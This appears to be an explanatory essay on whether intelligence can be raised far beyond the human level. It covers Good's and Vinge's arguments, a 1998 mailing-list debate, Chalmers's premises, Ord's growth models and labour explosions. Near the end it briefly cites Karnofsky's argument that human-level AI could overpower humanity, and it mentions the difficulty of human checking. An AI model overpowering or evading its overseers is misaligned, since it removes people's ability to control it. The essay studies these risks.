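# Whether intelligence can be greatly increased, in machines or in people, and what depends on the answer

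## What the question is and where it came from

Intelligence enhancement means raising the ability of a mind, human or artificial, to solve problems and reach its goals. Schooling already does this to a modest degree. People dispute whether intelligence can go far above the level of the cleverest people alive, and by what means. Much thinking about the long-term future assumes that it can. One example is the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of minds designs a more intelligent one and intelligence rises rapidly to far above the human level. The explosion stalls early or never starts if minds much better than human ones are impossible, or if each step upward takes vastly more resources than the last.

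### Intelligence as performance

The word "intelligence" can include understanding, wisdom and, for some writers, consciousness. Work on enhancement mostly leaves these aside and focuses on how well a system performs. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared definitions from psychology and AI research, and in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Range matters as much as achievement in this definition, so a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else scores poorly.

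Legg and Hutter also turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment with its own tasks and rewards, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so complicated environments get very little weight. The sum runs over every computable environment. Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because no general procedure finds K. The formula still defines a scale of intelligence without reference to people, and the human level has no special place on it. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) also deliberately leaves limits on time and memory out of the definition, so a system that does well by using enormous amounts of computing counts as intelligent.

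Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Hutter, still use this score, but only as a guide to thinking. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to support two informal landmarks. Artificial general intelligence matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The paper adds that current models already beat people at many tasks but lack generality, so a real system's abilities are likely to be uneven.

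The philosopher David Chalmers sets different thresholds. In *The Singularity* (2010), he uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He too measures intelligence by outputs alone, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they could be said to think.

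### Why an IQ of 300 has no fixed meaning

The way psychologists measure intelligence is poorly suited to this question. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in children's school grades in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, g. But g describes differences among people, so if everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no g to find, however high or low those abilities were. Finding the pattern in humans also doesn't guarantee that machines, or people altered in some new way, would show it.

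An IQ score is a ranking of a person's test result against other people's. Test-makers give the test to a large sample, set the average at 100, and adjust the raw scores to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. About two-thirds of people then score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130. Because the score only ranks people, the gap in ability between 100 and 115 need not equal the gap between 115 and 130.

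An IQ of 300 lies 13.3 standard deviations above the mean, and on a bell curve about one person in 10^40 would score that high. The top-ranked of the roughly 8 billion people alive would score near 195, which leaves nobody to rank above that. An older scoring method, which divided a child's mental age by the child's real age, gives a score of 300 to a four-year-old who passes the tests typical of twelve-year-olds, but that child is still no cleverer than a twelve-year-old.

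Problems with measuring intelligence don't affect whether superhuman minds are possible. A mind that solved problems no human could solve would be better at them than any human, whatever score it was given.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways minds can improve in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed gain lets a mind think the same thoughts faster. A person thinking at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time. A collective gain comes from putting more minds to work together or organising them better, as a company does, and it helps most with jobs that split into parts. A quality gain lets a mind do intellectual work that it could not have done before at any speed.

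The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave a good illustration of why the quality of a mind should be treated separately from its speed. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and wondered whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. He called a merely faster human mind "weak superhumanity" and kept "strong superhumanity" for something more, which he admitted was hard to describe.

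These kinds of gain overlap a little. Chalmers stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, but a faster mind would still score higher on a timed performance test. It could also use its extra time to design a better mind, so a gain in speed could eventually lead to a gain in intelligence.

Another distinction, between raising intelligence within the human range and raising it past the top of that range, matters more for interpreting the evidence. Only the second counts as significant enhancement, and success at the first is at best indirect evidence that the second is possible. A treatment that lifted people from an IQ of 85 to 115 would make an enormous difference to them, but it would put nobody ahead of the best existing minds. It might also work only by repairing damage or making up for a poor diet, in which case it would do nothing for someone healthy and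 brilliant.

### From Good to Vinge

The idea that machines might surpass human intelligence got its standard form in a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

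In this passage, Good assumes that there are plenty of better designs to find. A machine that beats every human at design will find better designs than humans do, if better designs exist. How much better they are, and how many further improvements can follow, depends on what designs are possible.

Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had at least considered that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling". Machines would then be useful for retrieving information but uninspired by gifted human standards, and the main hope of explosive progress would rest on specially bred men and women. But he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a baby's would cost many times more, and after that "a further small percentage increase in cost"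 would be enough to match a baby Newton or better. He offered no calculation for that last step, which is the one in dispute.

In an endnote, Good asked why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He considered whether a brain above a certain size might become unmanageable, as a business or a country can, but he preferred more mundane explanations, such as the size of head a human can carry without becoming top-heavy. The explanation matters for machines, which would not be limited by head size but might be limited by the difficulty of organising a larger system.

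Vinge brought the idea to a wider public at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Researchers might build computers that are superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligence.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman.
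- Biology might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge called the event the Singularity, a point past which old models of the future stop working. All but the biological route to it depended largely on better hardware. Given the steady progress of hardware, he said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He suspected that amplifying people would be easier than building minds from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

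Having several routes reasonably gave Vinge more confidence, since one may be open if another is blocked. But a limit on how good any mind can be would block all of them. Vinge did consider that machines might never reach the human level. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and progress might level off before machines caught up. But he had "little doubt" that machines would go beyond the human level once they reached it.

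### The 1998 debate and Billy Brown's question

The economist Robin Hanson felt that Vinge's idea had attracted thousands of conversations but little critical examination. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how he tried to remedy this. He invited 34 people to comment, thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Then, from 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would lift the limits on human life and thought. Hanson had also invited Good, who was not among the thirteen.

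This put the premise in dispute. Hanson suspected that the easy improvements would run out, and the philosopher Max More expected human-level AI to arrive but doubted that anything far superior would follow easily. Vinge replied that More's view was unusual, since most people he met found human-level machines harder to believe in than the next step. He also described, without claiming it was true, a way the whole prospect could fail. Under "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, so every tenfold increase in hardware power would add the same fixed amount of effectiveness. In a follow-up message, *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson wrote that the essential difference was timing, with Vinge expecting within a few years what most people would accept over a billion years.

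Billy Brown, a list member who signed his messages with a Microsoft engineering certificate, had read the debate and wanted to get at what lay underneath. Replying to Hanson that December, Brown (1998) pointed out that an AI which raises its own intelligence by 1 percent has learned nothing about how hard the next 1 percent will be. He also proposed a rough formula:

progress per unit of time = (R × P × I) / (T × C)

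R is the resources each researcher has, P is the number of researchers, and I is their average intelligence. T is the level of technology already reached, which makes further advances harder, and C is the time and effort researchers spend communicating. Past progress came mostly from growth in R and P and a fall in C. Enhancement would make I grow too. The formula is suggestive, but it requires a unit of intelligence that can be doubled, and IQ is not such a unit.

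In January 1999 Brown spelled out what a runaway AI would require. His list of 7 January had six conditions:

1. People can build an AI that writes software as well as a human.
2. It arrives only once hardware much faster than the human mind exists.
3. It arrives before human enhancement is well under way.
4. Beings far more intelligent than humans can exist.
5. Higher intelligence does not demand an extraordinary explosion in computing power.
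6. A large enough lead in intelligence and speed defeats any advantage in resources.

He wrote, "Discard any one of these, and you no longer have a problem." The fourth and fifth are the plainest form of the enhancement question.

Eleven days later Brown made the general claim that the outcome depends on "questions about natural law", such as how hard it is to increase human intelligence. Depending on the answers, he wrote, either the first AI past some threshold quickly becomes a superintelligence or "we have nothing to fear". This goes beyond the list of six, in which the possibility of much greater intelligence is necessary for the danger but far from sufficient. The phrase "natural law" is still useful because it frames the difficulty of enhancement as a fact to discover. There may be several such facts, since improving a brain and improving a program need not be equally hard.

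Brown then tried to work out the answer in three posts. In *Intelligence, IE, and SI*, Brown (1999) starts from what an entity can do. He imagines a graph with cognitive abilities along the horizontal axis and the level of each on the vertical. In his view, what people call intelligence is the area under the curve, distorted by their opinions about which abilities matter. An entity is human-equivalent if its total falls in the human range, transhuman if it lies well beyond that range, and a superintelligence if it is astronomically large, even if the entity is very bad at some things.

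With this picture, one can speak of a single intelligence while granting that abilities vary. But another list member, Hal Finney, immediately saw a problem with the scale, and asked how much better someone must do to score 400 instead of 350. Brown proposed devising an open-ended test for each ability and weighting the results by subjective importance. He conceded that the total would mean little for a mind without a roughly human spread of abilities, so that an AI and an enhanced human with equal scores would not be equivalent. In the same message he described a superintelligence as having at least thousands of times the raw processing power of a brain. This description measures hardware instead of ability, when the question at issue was how much ability a given amount of hardware produces.

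The second post argues that if general intelligence is a sum of particular abilities, it can increase only if those abilities can. Brown sorted problem-solving methods into searches through possible actions, systems that extract patterns from data, and stores of past solutions. Faster hardware helps with searching and pattern-finding but does little for a store of solutions, which needs experience.

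From there Brown reached four means of enhancement in the third post.

- **Speed.** Faster hardware at first just makes the mind think the same thoughts sooner, but with modest changes to its software the mind can turn the extra computing into ability. Brown expected geometric increases in processing power to yield at least linear improvements in most abilities.
- **Optimisation.** Better algorithms and rules of thumb can improve performance by several orders of magnitude. Then the known tricks run out, and further gains depend on invention, which is laborious and erratic.
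- **Temporary specialisation.** A mind in software could throw most of its processing power at whatever it is working on. Brown guessed that this would equal a speed-up of 10 to 100 times.
- **Long thought.** A mind with enough memory could take up to 1,000 times longer over a problem and reach answers that would normally need a higher intelligence on faster hardware, as long as the problem can wait.

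Three of these are ways of spending more computing on a problem, so much of the scheme depends on how much ability extra computing adds. Brown estimated that ability rises by a fixed amount each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor, which is much the same relationship as in Vinge's pessimistic "Counterpoint". Only optimisation avoids this constraint, and Brown expected its gains to run out. The series also assumes, for the sake of argument, that there is no hidden limit on the complexity of minds, so it explores how enhancement might work but cannot settle whether such a limit would stop it.

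When a fellow list member complained in September 1999 that "determined by the laws of physics" was an empty phrase, Brown described two possible futures. If intelligence is extremely complex and human-level minds can't understand it, AI advances slowly and enhanced humans have a good chance of staying in charge. If comprehensible programming can produce intelligence, a sentient AI can understand its own workings, and people have essentially no chance of keeping up. Brown never claimed to know the answer, but he thought the slow future somewhat more likely.

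People arguing about enhancement, then and since, have given three main answers. The first is that intelligence can rise far beyond the best human level, in machines, in people or in both. The second is that it can't, either because the goal is out of reach or because there is no single thing called intelligence to raise, which would make the question itself confused. The third is that minds can pass the best human level, but soon afterwards each further gain is so much harder than the last that progress dwindles.

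## What follows if the answer is yes, no or only partly

The answer matters most to the claim that machines slightly more intelligent than people would lead to machines far more intelligent. Good argued for that claim in a few sentences. In 2010 Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument as a series of premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Chalmers's three premises

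- Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Together the premises imply that superintelligence will arrive before too long. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to build the next machine. A worldwide ban on AI research could therefore prevent superintelligence without refuting the argument, which is about what minds can build.

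Chalmers has two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a physical machine, and if people can simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a smaller role, partly because of an objection from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. They argue that any beings who ask how easily intelligence evolves must live somewhere it did evolve, so its evolution on Earth may be poor evidence that it evolves easily.

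Neither argument bears on minds better than human ones. A person could accept both arguments and still hold that the best human minds are as good as minds can be. Chalmers himself points out that beyond a certain point, simulating a brain more accurately does not make the simulation more intelligent.

The question of feasibility arises at the extension step, from the first AI to a more intelligent one. Chalmers expects people to create AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve, and so to surpass the first version soon afterwards. An opponent can reply that human intelligence is already at or near the maximum, that no easy path leads from minds like the human one to better ones, or that better minds are possible but human designers can't create them.

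Amplification requires much more. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some factor, and each system can build a successor more intelligent than itself by at least the same factor, the series eventually passes any given level. With gains of 10 percent per generation, intelligence would grow a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers admits that this depends on the scale. A series that grows quickly on one measure of intelligence grows slowly on the logarithm of that measure, so he limits the argument to measures that fit the ordinary sense of "far more intelligent."

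### Room, reach and return

The premises rely on three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that minds better than human ones are possible. The second is that people can produce such minds by improving either machines or themselves. The third is that each gain in intelligence helps to produce the next. An intelligence explosion requires the first two claims to be true, but both could be true without an explosion following.

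When a technology speeds up research on its successor, the feedback loop can still fizzle out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful commercial plain-paper copier, released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, and Xerox's own researchers could then develop the next copier a little sooner, but the loop fizzled out almost instantly. The same might happen with a drug that made scientists more intelligent than anyone now alive, if it didn't make the next drug much easier to find.

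The missing assumption is that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If it is true, a designer 10 percent more intelligent than its predecessor could make systems 10 percent more intelligent than those its predecessor could make.

He also describes how the thesis might fail. Suppose that a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If intelligence starts at 100, it rises to 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9, and it keeps rising with every generation but never passes 121.4.

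The gains could also shrink more slowly. If the first were 10 percent and the next ones were a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, intelligence would have no upper limit. But a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10^19 generations, so there would still be a limit in practice.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already require every step to be at least as large as δ. This is correct, but it doesn't show that steps of that size are possible. Chalmers accepts that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

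His own evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggests that small differences between designers lead to large differences in what they design, since Alan Turing's abilities led to the computer and an average person's lead to nothing important. But this comparison shows only that whether something gets invented can depend on the designer's ability. It doesn't show how much better a mind a more able designer would produce.

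### Ord's growth equation

A generation in Chalmers's argument could last a week or a century. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines an equation that brings time in:

dA/dt = k · A^r

Here A is some measure of an AI system's capability, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how much an increase in capability speeds up further progress. At r = 0 the increase has no effect, and at r = 1 doubling A doubles the rate of progress. The table shows what happens if A starts at 1 and initially rises at 10 percent a year.

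| r | Type of growth | A after 9 years | Years until A reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slows down | 1.7 | about 50,000 |
| 0 | Same amount every year | 1.9 | 990 |
| 0.5 | Speeds up, but less than exponentially | 2.1 | 180 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.5 | 46 |
| 2 | Faster than exponential | 10 | 9.9 |

When r is above 1, A becomes infinite in the equation at a definite date, which is year ten in the last row. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He and others think the equation may describe part of A's growth, after which A must follow some other pattern.

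A low r makes progress slow, but A still grows without limit however low r is. In Chalmers's failing case, progress stops at 121.4. People call both "diminishing returns", but they require different evidence. If each improvement takes more resources than the last, that suggests a low r, but it doesn't show that progress has a maximum.

The equation also models improvement as continuous, although AI developers work in steps. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time needed to go around the feedback loop once. If each generation is 10 percent better than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 years with one-year generations, about 12 years with three-month generations, and less than a year with one-week generations. With generations of fixed length, the proportionality thesis therefore gives ordinary exponential growth, and whether that growth is fast enough to be called an explosion depends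 on the generation time.

Ord proves that, in a stepwise model, capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. In an example the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could keep shrinking like this. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that training a leading AI model takes about three months, and new chip factories take years to build. Once the generation time stops falling, a fixed percentage gain per generation produces steady exponential growth, though it could be very steep.

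### What a ceiling does to the curve

To add a ceiling, Ord subtracts a term that is tiny at first and grows with A. For exponential growth the result is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling on capability, A. Capability rises exponentially while A is far below K, then slows and levels off as A approaches K, forming an S-shaped curve. The height of the ceiling determines how soon growth slows. If K is 1,000 times the starting level, capability that has already risen a hundredfold is still growing at about 90 percent of its original percentage rate. If K is 1.2 times the starting level, growth starts at one-sixth of the rate it would have without a ceiling.

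Ord lists several places where the ceiling might be:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system.
- Resources limit any given mind. The solar system has one star out of the galaxy's 200 billion, and reaching the others would take a very long time.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
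- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.
- Training data may lack information about some subjects, especially knowledge that people cannot put into words.
- The climb may stall earlier still, because of some weakness in the AI that began it.

Most of these limits would apply only to a particular way of building minds, so an explosion could stop at one of them and start again when somebody found a new kind of chip or algorithm. Nobody can predict a limit from early progress alone. Ord warns that the returns over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

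### Which later questions survive in each case

People who expect great changes from AI ask how fast intelligence would rise, whether humans could control the result, who would hold power and what place ordinary humans would have. How much these questions matter depends on whether intelligence can be greatly increased in machines, in people or in both.

If neither people nor machines can become clearly more intelligent than the best present-day humans, the question of how fast they would pass that level doesn't arise. The other questions depend on whether machines can at least match people. If machines can't, AI remains a tool, and controlling and owning it raises the same kinds of problem as other powerful tools do. If they can, companies could run enormous numbers of artificial workers, and people would still need to know who controls them and what work is left for humans.

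Enhancement might be possible only in people, if human thought depends on some process that engineers can't reproduce. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't rule it out. In that case, speed would be much less of a worry. If each improvement had to wait 25 years for a new generation to grow up, 49 generations would take over 1,200 years, although drugs or surgery could work faster. Chalmers notes that IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, which would add only 90 points in 300 years even if the trend continued.

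A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences drew a parallel with Good's argument, saying that a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher could train still better teachers, which should lead to a teaching explosion. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that limits on the brain's capacity may bring diminishing returns. The same could be true of other ways to improve people. If humans were enhanced, control would be mainly a political matter, because they would probably keep basic human values. But the distribution of power would be a severe problem if the first people to benefit could keep enhancement from everyone else, and the unenhanced would have to worry about their place.

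If enhancement is possible only in machines, all the questions still apply in full, and people can't keep up by improving their own biology. They might still add computers to their brains. Chalmers counts people with such implants as partly artificial, so on his definition some of them could qualify as AI+. If biological enhancement works too, he expects it to be "at best a first stage", since biological processing is slow and the brain's structure may limit what it can do.

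The difficulty of increasing machine intelligence also affects who gains from it, and greater difficulty would probably leave power less concentrated. Davidson and colleagues argue that if better software is enough for an intelligence explosion, power could become concentrated in one country or even one company, most likely in the United States, where most AI computing is located. If progress also needs better chips, the countries that help make them, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, gain influence. If it needs a great many new chip factories as well, power spreads across a much wider industrial base, including China and the Gulf states.

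The remaining possibility is that enhancement works but has a ceiling. If the ceiling is just above the best human, the situation is close to the one in which machines only match people. If it is very high, it makes little practical difference to anyone alive while intelligence is still rising towards it. Davidson and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that software could improve by a factor of 10^12 before it reaches physical limits. They measure this in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. But by their conversion, a thousandfold increase is equivalent to one improvement like that from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a factor of 10^12 amounts to four. It is unclear whether four such improvements would turn human-level AI into superintelligence.

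A limit on intelligence could also make a lead temporary. If every developer eventually reaches the same limit, the followers will catch up unless the leader has used its lead to stop them. But the leader may stay ahead if different methods have different limits.

### Feasibility in a probability tree

Some of these questions are conditional. For example, asking whether an intelligence explosion would go badly means asking what would happen if one occurred. Two people could give the same answer while disagreeing about its feasibility, as illustrated by the invented numbers below.

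| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Minds well beyond the best human are possible and within reach | 5% | 80% |
| If so, each gain feeds the next strongly enough for an explosion | 50% | 50% |
| If there is an explosion, it goes badly | 20% | 20% |
| There is an explosion and it goes badly | 0.5% | 8% |

The bottom row is the product of the three above it. The believer has sixteen times as much reason as the sceptic to worry about a bad explosion, but both put the chance that an explosion would go badly at 20 percent. Someone who moves from the sceptic's view of feasibility to the believer's should give more weight to the question of whether an explosion would go badly, but has no reason to change their answer to it just because their view of feasibility changed. The question loses all its weight only if feasibility is exactly zero. Whether anyone should study outcomes before settling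 feasibility is a separate question.

Evidence about whether an explosion will happen is usually also evidence about what kind it would be. A discovery that software improvements alone could drive an explosion would raise the chance of one and also suggest that it would be fast and controlled by few people. The 20 percent might then change too, but only because people had learned what kind of explosion to expect.

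### Growth in labour without growth in intelligence

Some questions about the effects of advanced AI do not depend on whether intelligence can rise far above the human level, because AI could greatly increase the amount of thinking in the world without improving its quality.

Chalmers argued in 2012 that speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to AI++, even if human minds are close to the best possible. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hundreds of minds would each have to think about 160 million times faster than a human to do this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a smaller speedup, with millions of copies of one model working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times human speed, five years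 of thought would take about 18 days. Amodei acknowledges that the physical world might hold the copies back, and much of the Manhattan Project was the physical work of building factories.

If AI could do the work of top AI researchers, one company might be able to run the equivalent of millions of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of words that language models produce). In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The calculation assumes that AI as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than present models.

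MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast an AI workforce could grow if its intelligence stayed fixed. Each year, efficiency gains let developers run about ten times as many copies on the same hardware, and the amount of hardware grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of copies could rise 25-fold. Human research effort grows by at most 4 percent a year.

Ord calls a feedback loop of this kind a labour explosion, as distinct from an intelligence explosion. In the models he examines, A stands for the efficiency of AI that is already as good at research as a human. Doubling A doubles the number of copies that run on the same computers, and those copies then look for further efficiencies. The exponent in the growth equation becomes

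r = 1 + λ − β

where λ measures how much extra researchers add to progress and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, and the intelligence of each copy never needs to change.

The historical data on AI research used by Chan and colleagues give weak support for a labour explosion. They take average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from these data, which makes r about 1.39. If r stayed at that value and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, whereas Ord takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and β unchanged, r would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate, although a lower λ might go with a lower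 β because both values come from the same data. The data also measure how efficiently models are trained, whereas the number of copies depends on how efficiently they run.

People also disagree about whether many copies of one mind would achieve as much as the same number of different people. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, defends the idea that AI could speed up its own development. A reader of their online summary objected that identical copies bring no new ideas or training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an imaginary talented researcher, Ava, could retrain and come up with new ideas, while a company that kept hiring would have to settle for less and less able people. The reader accepted that a few Avas would be worth having, but thought that a company made up entirely of them would share all her blind spots. Both points seem right, and they suggest that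 copies help most with work that splits into many separate tasks and least where progress depends on disagreement.

Even if AI only made progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of advances would arrive every year, which Ord considers dangerous in itself. Controlling AI would also remain a problem. Holden Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that "merely human-level" AI could overpower humanity by coming to rival it in population and resources. An argument against superintelligence may not answer this argument. The philosopher David Thorstad considers the growth assumptions poorly supported, but his *Against the singularity hypothesis* is about growth in the general intelligence of artificial agents, which a labour explosion doesn't require.

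Adding this possibility to the probability tree brings the sceptic's and the believer's risk estimates much closer together. Suppose both see a 30 percent chance of a labour explosion if there is no intelligence explosion, and a 10 percent chance that a labour explosion would go badly. This adds 2.9 percentage points to the sceptic's total risk and 1.8 to the believer's, for totals of 3.4 and 9.8 percent. The believer's total is now less than three times the sceptic's, and about 85 percent of the sceptic's total comes from machines no more intelligent than people.

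If the answer is no, AI's work would be easier to check. If no AI can think better than the best humans, a human expert with enough time could in principle follow any single piece of its work. The difficulty would be volume. With 20 million artificial researchers and 10,000 human checkers, each checker would have to review the output of 2,000 researchers every day.

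## The case that intelligence can be greatly increased

People who think minds can go far beyond the best human level usually combine four arguments. The human brain has limits that other minds need not share. Whatever method first produces human-level AI will probably be easy to improve. Digital minds have advantages brains lack, such as exact copying. There are also several ways to produce a better mind, so sceptics are right only if all of them fail. The first argument is about whether better minds are possible, and the other three are mostly about whether people can make them.

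### The brain beside the computer

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith writes that human mental abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". Human thought, even in groups and with technology, depends on brains that have to fit inside skulls, run on the energy a body can spare and send signals through slow cells. Other systems could escape some or all of these constraints. Carlsmith thinks it very likely that such systems could learn, reason and communicate much better than people do.

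Bostrom gives figures for the digital side in a passage of *Superintelligence* that lists ten advantages open to digital minds. AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The table combines his figures with Carlsmith's.

| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Just under 100 billion neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | As many processors as people can build, power and connect |
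| Speed of each part | About 200 signals a second at most | About 2 billion clock cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | 120 metres a second at most | Up to 300 million metres a second |
| Size | Must fit in the skull | A warehouse or larger |
| Power | About 20 watts | Up to a gigawatt or so at the largest AI sites |
| Working memory | Four or five items | Grows with the hardware |

Signal speed also limits size. If any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a signal has 5 milliseconds to travel each way. The system can then be at most 60 centimetres across if signals travel at 120 metres a second, or 1,500 kilometres across if they travel at the speed of light.

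A 2-gigahertz processor's clock runs ten million times faster than a neuron fires, but a brain uses its neurons all at once. With 10^14 synapses each passing 200 signals a second, the brain's peak is 2 × 10^16 signals a second, ten million times the number of cycles the processor completes in that time. The processor's clear advantage is in work that must be done one step at a time. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred such steps.

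Nobody knows how much computing a mind needs. Kaj Sotala, who has catalogued the strengths and weaknesses of digital minds, cites an estimate of between 10^18 and 10^25 operations a second for running a simulated human brain. The top of that range is ten million times the bottom, so nobody can yet say how much hardware would be left over for improvement. A biological brain runs on about 20 watts, so a gigawatt would power 50 million of them.

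The size of the birth canal may not be what kept human brains from growing larger. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that babies with much larger heads would not fit through it, which would explain why human brains never tripled in size. But some people have larger heads than average without harm to their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. One might then expect heads to have kept growing if larger brains were so useful. Yudkowsky answers that natural selection favors those who leave more descendants, who are not necessarily those who think best. For example, the mathematician John von Neumann, whom he uses as his example of the most intelligent human, had one child.

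Yudkowsky puts more weight on the brain's software. People play chess with visual systems that evolved to spot tigers, and they write programs with brains that evolved largely to outwit other people. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He concludes that there is "great visible headroom" above the human level. Bostrom adds that seeing feels effortless only because the brain has specialised machinery for it, so a mind with equally good machinery for engineering or programming would have a large advantage in those fields.

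Arithmetic is a weak example, because pocket calculators are far better at it than people and have no general intelligence. A brain can be badly designed for multiplication and still be fairly well designed for learning about the world. But it would be surprising if an organ with this many incidental limits were the best thinking machine that physics allows. We can't tell from the figures how much better another one could be.

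### Methods that people can extend

Chalmers thinks people can build a better mind. This goes further than saying such a mind is possible, and he bases it on his expectation that AI will come from an extendible method (one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems) or from a method that soon leads to one. AI+ (AI more intelligent than any human) then follows almost by definition, so most of the argument depends on how people first create AI.

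Improving a method of making minds does not always make the minds more intelligent. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers remarks, better sex would not make the babies geniuses, though genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain in detail, has a similar problem, since a perfect emulation of an average brain is an average mind.

But an emulation is much easier to experiment on than a living brain. Researchers could add neurons to one area of the cortex or make existing ones fire more readily. They could also run the emulation on faster hardware or use it to learn how thinking works. Chalmers therefore expects emulation to help people find an extendible method, even if emulation isn't one itself. Machine learning, the method behind current AI, already looks extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or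 train for longer.

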